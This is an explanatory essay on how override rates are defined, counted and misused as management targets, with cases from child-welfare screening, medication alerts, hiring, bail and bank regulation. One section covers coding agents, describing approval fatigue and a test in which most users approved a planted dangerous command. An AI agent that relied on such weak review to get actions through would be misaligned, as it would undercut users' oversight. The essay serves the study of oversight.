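# Override rates as management targets and their effect on human oversight of AI

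## What an override rate is and who counts it

An override rate is the share of an algorithm's recommendations that the people reviewing them reject or change. Hospitals, banks, welfare agencies and recruiters use software to recommend decisions, which staff then accept or reject. The software usually logs each response, so overrides are easy to count, and managers, engineers and inspectors all use the count.

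One such review desk is the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener collects the details and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol", which sets the decision to "screen in" so that a caseworker investigates unless someone changes it. A score of 12 or less in a household where every child is at least 7 sets the decision to "screen out". Other referrals get a score but no default. An intake supervisor may override either default, and the department writes that supervisors regularly do. Intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day. Staff have told researchers that at monthly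 meetings, an internal analytics team goes over how often they override the high-risk protocol.

A reviewer is a person who may accept or override a system's recommendation. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the system recommended, and the override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, says in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that a reviewer, whom it calls an operator, should have proper training and enough authority to override the system. Advisers in Poland's public employment service often lacked that authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally change the category, but some local managers discouraged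 or prohibited it because they feared scrutiny from above. An override rate from one of those offices would mostly have reflected the manager's instructions.

An override rate can be an indicator, which someone watches to learn something, or a target, on which someone's reward or punishment depends. An indicator can become a target without any announcement. Allegheny workers said they did not know whether the analytics team had an acceptable rate in mind, yet in some months they felt they had exceeded a limit.

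### What goes into the count

Two people counting overrides at the same desk can arrive at very different rates without either making a mistake.

Edits are an obvious source of disagreement about what counts as an override. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check the marks that a language model had given to 82 student answers in 20 minutes. Under the definition above, raising a mark from 6 to 7 is an override and counts the same as raising one from 0 to 7. An organization that counts only outright rejections will report a lower rate from the same work. 4Spot Consulting, a firm that advises on AI in hiring, recommends in *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* that recruiters fill in a required field recording whether they reviewed, modified or accepted each recommendation.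 In a companion guide, the firm counts modifications and rejections together. Faas and colleagues also list changing the system's inputs as a way of intervening, which an override count can easily miss. If a reviewer corrects a wrong entry and then accepts the software's new recommendation, the log records one agreement.

Hospitals have had trouble for years counting overrides of medication alerts, the warnings that software displays when a doctor prescribes an unusual dose or a drug that may harm the patient. A doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the prescription. At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* put the override rate at 61.9%. A later study at the same hospital, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), put it at 92.9%. The earlier study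 used only the log, so it did not count an override when a doctor dropped the order after the alert. Park and colleagues also read the patients' records and found that many doctors had dropped the order and then re-entered it. They counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later study covered only the emergency department, selected 20 alerts that doctors often override, and took place after the hospital had switched to another alert database. The later study's sample is better evidence of the definition's effect, because both definitions were applied to the same alerts. The sample included 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as not overridden, but the final count was 355 overrides. At least 155 of the 182 must therefore have been reclassified as overrides (arithmetic from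 the published counts).

The override rate also depends on how the software counts a person who doesn't respond, and designers often decide this without thinking about the rate. The alerts at the Seoul hospital required no response, so doctors who left a prescription unchanged were counted as overriding the warning, whether they had read it and disagreed or never noticed it. Inattention therefore raised the rate. At the Allegheny hotline, the default is already in place, so a supervisor who signs off without looking is counted as agreeing, which lowers the rate.

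Overrides also differ in direction, and lenders count the two kinds separately. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference on risk management, calls it a high-side override when staff reject an applicant whom the scoring system would accept, and a low-side override when they accept one whom it would reject. High-side overrides lose the bank business, and low-side overrides expose it to losses on loans. A branch whose 10% override rate is all high-side is very different from one whose 10% is all low-side, and a pooled figure hides the difference. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the first seventeen months of the Allegheny child welfare tool and found that staff went against it in both directions. They declined to investigate about a third of the referrals that the software had marked for mandatory investigation, and they chose to investigate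 around 30% of those with the lowest scores. Only the high scores carried a formal recommendation at the time, so a count of overrides would have included the first group and left out the second.

The denominator deserves the most suspicion because readers seldom see it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66% of the mandatory cases, which gives an override rate of 34%. The county, citing an earlier study, says that supervisors overrode about a quarter. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out referrals with no score on display (7.5%), then a further 19% that the law obliges the county to investigate, then 19% of the remainder because the family already had an open investigation. Excluding the last two groups is sensible because staff had no decision to make in them. But if an analyst included them, and flagged referrals fell into these groups as often as other referrals do,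 the 34% would become about 22%. The published figures may differ for another reason, such as the months they cover, but the choice of denominator alone could produce a gap of that size.

These problems also affect comparisons between organizations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies of medication alerts, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For alerts about elderly patients, rates ranged from 2.1% to 87.1%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between hospitals and alerts. Park and colleagues call for a standard definition of an override.

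Even when the set of cases is fixed, the override rate depends on whose decisions are counted. In Allegheny, a screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the decision. If a screener recommends dropping a high-risk referral and the supervisor refuses, a count of final decisions misses the attempted override. A count of screeners' recommendations would include it, and would probably be higher. The 34% includes only overrides that supervisors approved. Both counts are valid, but managers need the count of recommendations to assess screeners' judgment and the count of final decisions to learn what happened to families.

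An override rate averaged over cases can differ from one averaged over people. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. The 544 prescribers who triggered 20 alerts or fewer had an average rate of 70%. The other 40, who triggered almost half of the alerts, had a rate of 90.5%, so the overall rate describes neither group.

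### Four numbers that resemble it

Override rates often appear on dashboards beside other percentages that sound like the same measure. A hypothetical insurer, for example, might receive 10,000 claims in a month. Its software pays 6,000 without human review and sends the other 4,000 to reviewers, each with a recommendation. The reviewers accept 3,400 recommendations, override 360 and pass 240 claims to a specialist. Later, 500 claimants appeal and 150 of them win.

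| Number | What it counts | Out of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recommendations that reviewers reject or change | 4,000 reviewed | 9% |
| Acceptance rate | Recommendations that reviewers accept | 4,000 reviewed | 85% |
| Escalation rate | Cases that reviewers pass to someone else | 4,000 reviewed | 6% |
| No-touch share | Cases that no person looks at | 10,000 received | 60% |
| Reversal rate on appeal | Decisions that an appeal overturns | 500 appealed | 30% |

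The override rate equals 100% minus the acceptance rate only when reviewers have two options. That was so in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of warnings about painkillers for patients with certain genes, in which clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) and overrode the other 882 (37%). A manager at the insurer who subtracts 85 from 100 and reports a 15% override rate is counting 240 escalated claims as disagreements, though the reviewers have not yet agreed or disagreed on them. If the specialist then rejects the software's recommendation in half of those claims, the insurer can report 9% or 12%, depending on whether it counts the specialist's decisions as well as the desk's.

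The no-touch share is a subtler problem because it changes the denominator of the override rate. Say the insurer finds 2,000 easy claims on which reviewers always agreed with the software, and starts paying those automatically too. Reviewers still override 360 claims, now out of 2,000, so the rate doubles to 18% even though the software and the reviewers' standards haven't changed. The boundary between touched and untouched claims is also less firm than it looks in the table. EDPS holds that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. On that view, some of the 3,400 acceptances belong with the 6,000 untouched claims.

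Appeals differ from overrides in timing and in who starts them. EDPS concentrates on review before the output has any effect. Similarly, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) uses "human oversight" for human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. The person affected files an appeal afterwards to challenge the final decision, which may be the software's or the reviewer's, so a successful appeal can overturn an override. Appeals also cover a skewed set of cases, since claimants contest refusals but have no reason to contest payments they should not have received.

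### Who watches the rate

Managers watch the override rate because reviewers' time is expensive and disagreeing tends to take more of it than agreeing. The Allegheny department acknowledges that some screeners interviewed were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with a score. 4Spot Consulting assigns the override rate to the recruiting manager, who is also responsible for how many candidates the recruiters get through.

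Model owners can use override rates to find where the model performs badly. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often dismissed, reasoning that these were probably less relevant. A panel of clinicians then judged only 28 of the 382 sampled alerts clinically relevant. For this purpose, a high override rate is useful information about the software, and an owner would want reviewers to override freely, preferably giving a reason.

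Auditors and regulators worry instead about whether anyone is reviewing at all. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can provide it. He wants agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An override is one of the few traces that a working review leaves, so a rate near zero raises questions about whether reviewers can or do reject the algorithm's output, whatever the legal standard for human review.

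Bank examiners, by contrast, tend to favor fewer overrides. Lenders treat an override as a type of exception to policy. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a compliance vendor's guide, quotes the Federal Reserve's examination manual, which lists "few exceptions to established policies and procedures" among the marks of strong risk management. So even people who check others' work disagree on whether a higher or lower override rate is better.

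Allegheny County has used its overrides in more than one of these ways. In public, the department cites evidence that staff do not follow the tool blindly to argue that it has not displaced human judgment. Workers say that, internally, they had to explain frequent overrides to the analytics team.

Managers who use the override rate to judge performance tend to interpret it in one of two ways. Some take a low rate to mean that automation has succeeded and that, because reviewers found little to correct, the organization can cut review hours or let more cases through without review. Others take a high rate to mean that reviewers are inefficient and spend paid time second-guessing a system that is more accurate than they are. The Allegheny department comes close to this second view. After reporting that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins, it adds that readers should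 weigh the screeners' reluctance against the large literature on bias and error in human judgment. 4Spot Consulting instead treats a very low rate as a sign that reviewers are approving recommendations without examining them, and a very high rate as a sign that the AI is underperforming.

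## What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate doesn't show how often the software was wrong or whether reviewers rejected the right recommendations. A manager needs to know both to tell whether a low rate is a good sign.

### One number and three unknowns

Suppose reviewers see a batch of recommendations, and a share p of them are wrong. This share is the AI error rate. Reviewers override some of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, some of the correct ones. The share of wrong recommendations that they override is the catch rate, h. The share of correct recommendations that they override is the false override rate, f. Overrides of wrong recommendations therefore make up p·h of the batch, and overrides of correct ones make up (1 − p)·f. Adding them gives the override rate, r:

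r = p·h + (1 − p)·f

The override rate is the error rate (p) times the catch rate (h), plus the share of correct recommendations (1 − p) times the false override rate (f). Measuring p, h or f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and that usually takes an expert and a second look at the cases. One equation can't determine three unknowns, so very different review desks can have the same override rate. Here are three hypothetical desks that each override 100 of 1,000 recommendations.

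| | Desk A | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers override | 82 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers override | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| Override rate (r) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate (p) | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Catch rate (h) | 82% | 10% | 33% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Missed errors | 18 | 45 | 200 |

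Reviewers at desk A examine the cases and judge them well. Desk B has better software and a reviewer who rejects one case in ten at random and so catches one error in ten. Desk C has poor software and reviewers who override only when they are certain. They never reject a correct recommendation but miss 200 errors.

The desks also differ in how much good the review does. If overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes it and overriding a correct one always produces a mistake, Desk A ends with 36 wrong decisions (18 missed errors and 18 mistaken overrides), where the software alone would have made 100. Desk C ends with 200 instead of 300, and Desk B ends with 140 instead of 50. The people affected by Desk B's decisions would then be better off without the review.

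To tell the desks apart, an auditor has to sample accepted recommendations as well as overrides. An auditor who sampled only overrides would catch desk B, where only 5 of the 100 were right, but would rank desk C above desk A, because every override at desk C was right. The 200 missed errors are all among the 900 recommendations that reviewers accepted.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose desk A's rate falls from 10% to 6%. If developers halved the software's error rate and reviewers caught the same share of errors as before, missed errors fell from 18 to 9. If the software stayed the same and the reviewers' catch rate dropped from 82% to 42%, missed errors rose from 18 to 58. Where managers have set a target for the rate, the fall could also mean that reviewers now want to be surer before they override.

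Once someone has measured the error rate separately, the override rate limits how well reviewers could be doing. If an audit finds that 30% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 10%, they have caught at most a third of the errors. If only 5% are wrong and reviewers still override 10%, at least half of the overrides rejected correct recommendations. Perfect reviewers, who catch every error and reject nothing else, would have an override rate equal to the error rate, so the ideal rate differs between systems and changes when a system's error rate changes.

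### How Allegheny staff responded to miscalculated scores

Organizations learn more by comparing how often reviewers override wrong recommendations with how often they override correct ones, but they rarely know which recommendations are wrong. A software fault at the Allegheny hotline let researchers make the comparison. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. They studied 11,802 referrals in which staff had seen a score and were free to decide. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones, but some errors moved a referral across the threshold for mandatory investigation.

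Staff overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw. Their catch rate for labels that appeared only because of the fault was 43%, so they let 57% of those stand. The false override rate must therefore have been below 34%. If staff had overridden labels at random, the catch rate and the false override rate would be equal, so they were exercising some judgment. The gap is modest, though. If a fifth of the labels were faulty, the false override rate would be about 32%.

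The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. The results of those investigations support these choices. After visiting the families, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals investigated in this band and only 15% of the others. The override rate covered only the highest scores, so it would include none of these decisions.

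How staff managed this is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the county's records, where the correct values remained, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers were studying past decisions, so they could not vary these conditions to test them. Staff may have judged each case on its own facts, without noticing that any score was wrong. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The researchers also found that introducing the tool raised the investigation rate for such referrals from 58% to 71%. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because a score that was far too low can't have prompted anyone to investigate.

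In the paper, a faulty label is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family, and caseworkers did not visit the families whom staff screened out, so nobody can count all the errors that staff missed. The paper also doesn't cover the pressure that workers have reported over frequent overrides. That pressure might lead staff to let more faulty labels through.

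### High override rates that experts judged correct

In medicine, researchers can check overrides against the patient's records. A medication alert in effect recommends that the doctor change or drop a prescription, so the recommendation is wrong when the alert doesn't apply to the patient. Park and colleagues published enough detail about the Seoul emergency department to calculate all three unknowns. Their panel judged 354 of the 382 alerts irrelevant, an error rate of 92.7%. Doctors overrode 340 of the irrelevant alerts, a catch rate of 96%. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, a false override rate of 54%.

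Doctors who made no mistakes would have overridden 92.7% of these alerts, and the real doctors overrode 92.9%. A manager who saw only the 92.9% might conclude that the doctors were ignoring safety warnings, although 340 of the overrides were justified. Comparing that figure with the alerts' error rate could instead make the doctors look nearly flawless and hide the 15 relevant warnings they dismissed. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can get into the habit of overriding after enough false alarms and then overlook the alerts that matter. In the formula, this means a high p can raise f.

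From the hospital's log alone, the doctors seemed to be choosing at random, since relevant alerts made up 7% of the alerts logged as overridden and 7.7% of those logged as not overridden. The panel's figures also have weaknesses. The focus on often-dismissed alerts raises the error rate, and the sample included only 28 relevant alerts. Panel members, rating separately, agreed only moderately on whether an alert was relevant, and less well on whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

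Other researchers have judged samples of overrides without looking at the alerts that clinicians followed. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, clinicians overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%), so even the heaviest overriders were usually right. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin.

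The result was much worse for alerts about kidney function, which had a 78.2% override rate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* classified only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29%) as appropriate. Most of these involved patients whose kidney function had temporarily dipped below the drug's threshold or was fluctuating around it. If the sample is typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 55% of all the kidney alerts. Experts approved of 68% of overrides in the primary-care study (override rate 60%), 29% in the kidney study (78%) and 96% in the Seoul study (93%), so the study with the middle override rate had by far the worst overrides.

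*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. One intensive-care study in that review covered several types of alert in the same hospital. Clinicians overrode 97.1% of the kidney alerts, and the judges approved of 87.5% of the overrides they examined. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about elderly patients, and the judges approved of 14.3% of those they examined. Because clinicians overrode so few of the elderly alerts, they wrongly dismissed only about 2% of them, compared with 12% of the kidney alerts, if the examined overrides are typical.

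Experts in these studies judged whether an override was "appropriate," generally by whether the reason for it fit published guidelines and the patient's chart. Only five of the 23 studies in the review also checked whether patients were harmed, and all five reported more adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides.

### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Users of AI agents generate override data on a far larger scale, usually with no expert to check it. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission before it acts, and a user who refuses is overriding it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at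 97%. If the company counted the same way both times, the override rate fell from 7% to 3%.

The fall could be due to better software, because a more capable model proposes fewer commands worth refusing, but it could equally be due to tired users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The set of commands that users review is also changing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing quickly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts bypassed, so the rate doesn't count the commands in those sessions.

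Anthropic tried to measure the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the fatigue explanation, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts with an automated check, so a low figure helped its case. The testers had none of their own code at risk and may have been less careful than developers on a real project.

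Even if the 13.6% holds for ordinary users, it does little to explain the 3% refusal rate. With h at 0.136 and r at 0.03, the formula allows the share of dangerous commands to be anything from zero to 22%. The upper end is implausibly high, and Anthropic thinks that most of an agent's commands are routine, but the approval data alone can't rule it out.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes the contrast as evidence that users scrutinize plans but approve commands with little thought. There are more benign explanations: a user can reject a plan as a matter of taste, and commands that carry out an approved plan should need fewer refusals. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This is reasonable as long as the agent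 follows the plan, but if it departs from the plan and users keep approving its commands, the refusal rate stays low.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of the same product, found that experienced users gave the agent automatic approval more often but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action automatically approved in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Experienced users would therefore seem to supervise less if a manager counted refused prompts, but more if the manager counted interruptions.

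Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to a change in how they supervise, in which they stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but harder work could also raise the rate, since Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks and suspects that experienced users bring more of them. It also found that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, so a count of overrides draws disproportionately on easy work.

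Many interruptions are not overrides. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Treating every interruption as a disagreement would overstate how often users thought the agent was wrong.

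Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025. By itself, that drop could mean that the software improved or that staff became less careful. The agent's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same months, which makes better software the likelier explanation. But the success rate covers only those tasks, so it doesn't show what mistakes staff let through in routine work.

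## The argument for keeping overrides low

Anthropic's staff stepped in less often as their coding agent got better at hard tasks, and no manager would object to a fall of that kind. Some managers go further and ask reviewers to override less while the software stays the same. Their case has four steps:

1. On the task in question, the system is on average at least as accurate as the reviewers.
2. The reviewers' overrides make outcomes worse on average.
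3. Managers can't tell good overrides from bad ones case by case.
4. So a ceiling, meaning a maximum override rate that reviewers are expected to keep to, improves results.

Defenders of this argument claim that harmful overrides outweigh helpful ones, and that an organization that can't tell them apart does better with fewer of both. They can accept that some overrides protect people from serious mistakes, so a single such case doesn't refute them.

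### How good reviewers have to be

Software that beats its reviewers on average can still gain from their overrides. A reviewer who would do worse than the software if left to decide every case may know something decisive about a few of them, and override only there. What matters is whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they create. Suppose that a right override removes one mistake, a wrong override adds one, and both mistakes cost the same. With p for the error rate, h for the catch rate and f for the false override rate, overriding then improves results only when

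p·h > (1 − p)·f, which is the same as h/f > (1 − p)/p.

If the software errs in 30% of cases, reviewers must be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one for their overrides to fix more errors than they introduce. If it errs in 5%, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

As AI software becomes more accurate, overrides are less likely to improve decisions overall, even if reviewers are just as good at spotting errors. For example, a reviewer might override 40% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones. If the software has a 20% error rate, this reviewer will make 160 right overrides and 80 wrong ones in 2,000 recommendations, a net gain of 80 correct decisions. If the error rate falls to 5%, the same reviewer will make 40 right overrides and 95 wrong ones, a net loss of 55.

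The software can also become less accurate, for instance when it processes kinds of cases that its developers never saw. If its error rate climbs back to 20%, the reviewer's overrides become useful again, and the override rate rises from about 7% to 12%. A ceiling of 8% would therefore have restricted this reviewer only once the overrides became useful, not while they were doing harm.

Letting a wrong recommendation through is rarely exactly as harmful as overriding a correct one. If the two were equally harmful, then at a 5% error rate reviewers would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one for their overrides to do more good than harm. If letting a wrong recommendation through is ten times as harmful, that ratio drops to 1.9. Any claim that overrides do harm on average therefore depends on an estimate of how harmful each mistake is.

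The argument's first step is also false for some systems. A doctor who followed every sampled alert in the Seoul emergency department would have been right 7% of the time. The department's doctors made the choice the expert panel's ratings called for in 92% of cases, so a cap on overriding those alerts would have made no sense.

### What overriding did to hires, profits and bail decisions

Economists and management researchers have measured the effect of overrides where the system was good enough that keeping overrides low might help. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms bought an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was a persistent problem for these firms, which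 paid for weeks of training although the median worker stayed only 99 days. Because the firms introduced the test at different times across sites, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers looked at 445 managers who had the test and hired about 91,000 people. They counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and divided the total by the maximum possible for that group of applicants. This exception rate averaged 22%. Among managers at the same site, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The test also lengthened stays less at sites with more exceptions, by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate but only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above the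 average (arithmetic from the published estimates).

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't assign exceptions at random, and their data showed who was hired but not who had turned down an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would therefore appear to have made an exception. The main result held when they restricted the data to groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers are less likely to run out of green applicants. They also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over green and yellow applicants stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Managers might have been giving up longer service to get faster workers,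 but the researchers found no sign of this in output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires.

Frequent overriders may still differ from other managers in ways the researchers couldn't see. An experiment avoids much of that problem. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but the effect varied by product. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products, probably because the tool has little sales history for newer products, while merchants can draw on what they know about the market.

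Bail is harder to study because a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have missed a hearing or committed a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm predicts the risk of such misconduct and recommends release or detention. Because defendants come before judges more or less at random, they could use the results of lenient judges to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released. They then compared the misconduct rate under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants. Keeping the share equal prevents a judge who simply preferred to release more people from looking like a bad predictor.

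Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than chance. Results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes as misconduct.

Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues in which most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite a finding by Finkelstein and colleagues that doctors and their close relatives are less likely to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information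 about the patient.

The hiring, retail and bail studies use statistical tools, and some of the data are old. The bail data begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Today's language models are often more capable, which supports the argument's first step, but reviewers of their work may fail in a different way. Anthropic's testers, for instance, let through most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and a limit on refusals would not have helped. That kind of result is a reason to improve the review or replace it with something that works.

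### Telling good overrides from bad ones

An employer that sees a yellow applicant hired over a green one can't easily tell why. The interview may have revealed a talent that the test missed, or the manager and the applicant may have had a hobby in common. Hoffman and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model, in which a manager's payoff from hiring someone is

U = (1 − k)·a + k·b.

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, and b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared background or a mistaken impression of talent. The weight k runs from 0 for an unbiased manager to 1 for a manager who ignores the firm's interest. Each manager also has some private information about a. In the model, managers make more exceptions as k rises or as their private information becomes more precise. A high exception rate can therefore belong to a biased manager or to an unusually perceptive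 one, and only the results of the hires can distinguish them.

In the bail court, the override rate didn't help identify the good judges. Judges who beat the algorithm and judges who lost to it overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar years of experience and political affiliations, so a court couldn't easily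 have identified the good judges from their résumés.

Managers are therefore right that they can't judge most overrides one at a time, but they can often judge them in groups once the results come in. The retailer learned that its merchants' overrides helped on growing products, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that many firms already have the data needed to repeat their hiring analysis. Bank regulation sometimes requires such records, as in the Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) rules, under which banks that rate borrowers with models must identify overrides and track their performance separately.

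Tracking which overrides help has limits. The bail study needed near-random assignment and a lot of statistical work to compare judges fairly, and an office with three reviewers and a few dozen overrides a year would learn little about any one reviewer. Some mistakes take years to surface, or never do. Even so, an organization that could find out which overrides help but hasn't tried has little basis for claiming that it can't tell.

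### A high rate as a warning about the model

Managers who call reviewers inefficient blame them for a high override rate, but for fifteen years US bank supervisors told banks to consider whether the model was at fault. The Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covers the statistical models that banks use for purposes such as lending and pricing. The text published by the OCC (2011) describes overrides as an indication that the model has limitations or is not, in some respect, performing as intended. Under the guidance, banks should examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign" that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

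A high override rate and overrides that consistently improve on the model are separate tests, and the second is much better. If overrides consistently improve on the model, staff know something that the model should take into account. A high rate by itself is ambiguous. Judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm frequently, yet it was the better predictor for 90% of them, so rebuilding it because of the override rate would have fixed the wrong thing. The guidance allows for this by saying "often" and telling banks to look into the reasons. This makes it better than the inefficient-reviewer reading, which assumes the reviewer is at fault before anyone has investigated.

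The guidance also warns that if a credit-risk model doesn't quickly reflect changes in a bank's lending practices, the bank may make costly decisions before anyone notices that the model has deteriorated. Loan officers who deal with applicants might notice earlier, and a rise in their overrides would be one of the first signs. A bank with a fixed cap on overrides would lose some of that warning.

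On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which doesn't mention overrides. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance keeps the broader advice to monitor models, compare their output with real outcomes and listen to the people who use them. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing.

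The Federal Reserve explains the revision as a move toward principles that each bank can adapt to its own size and risks. It does not argue in the letter that the old reading of overrides was wrong. But a bank manager can no longer cite current US guidance for the view that a high override rate may be a sign of a bad model.

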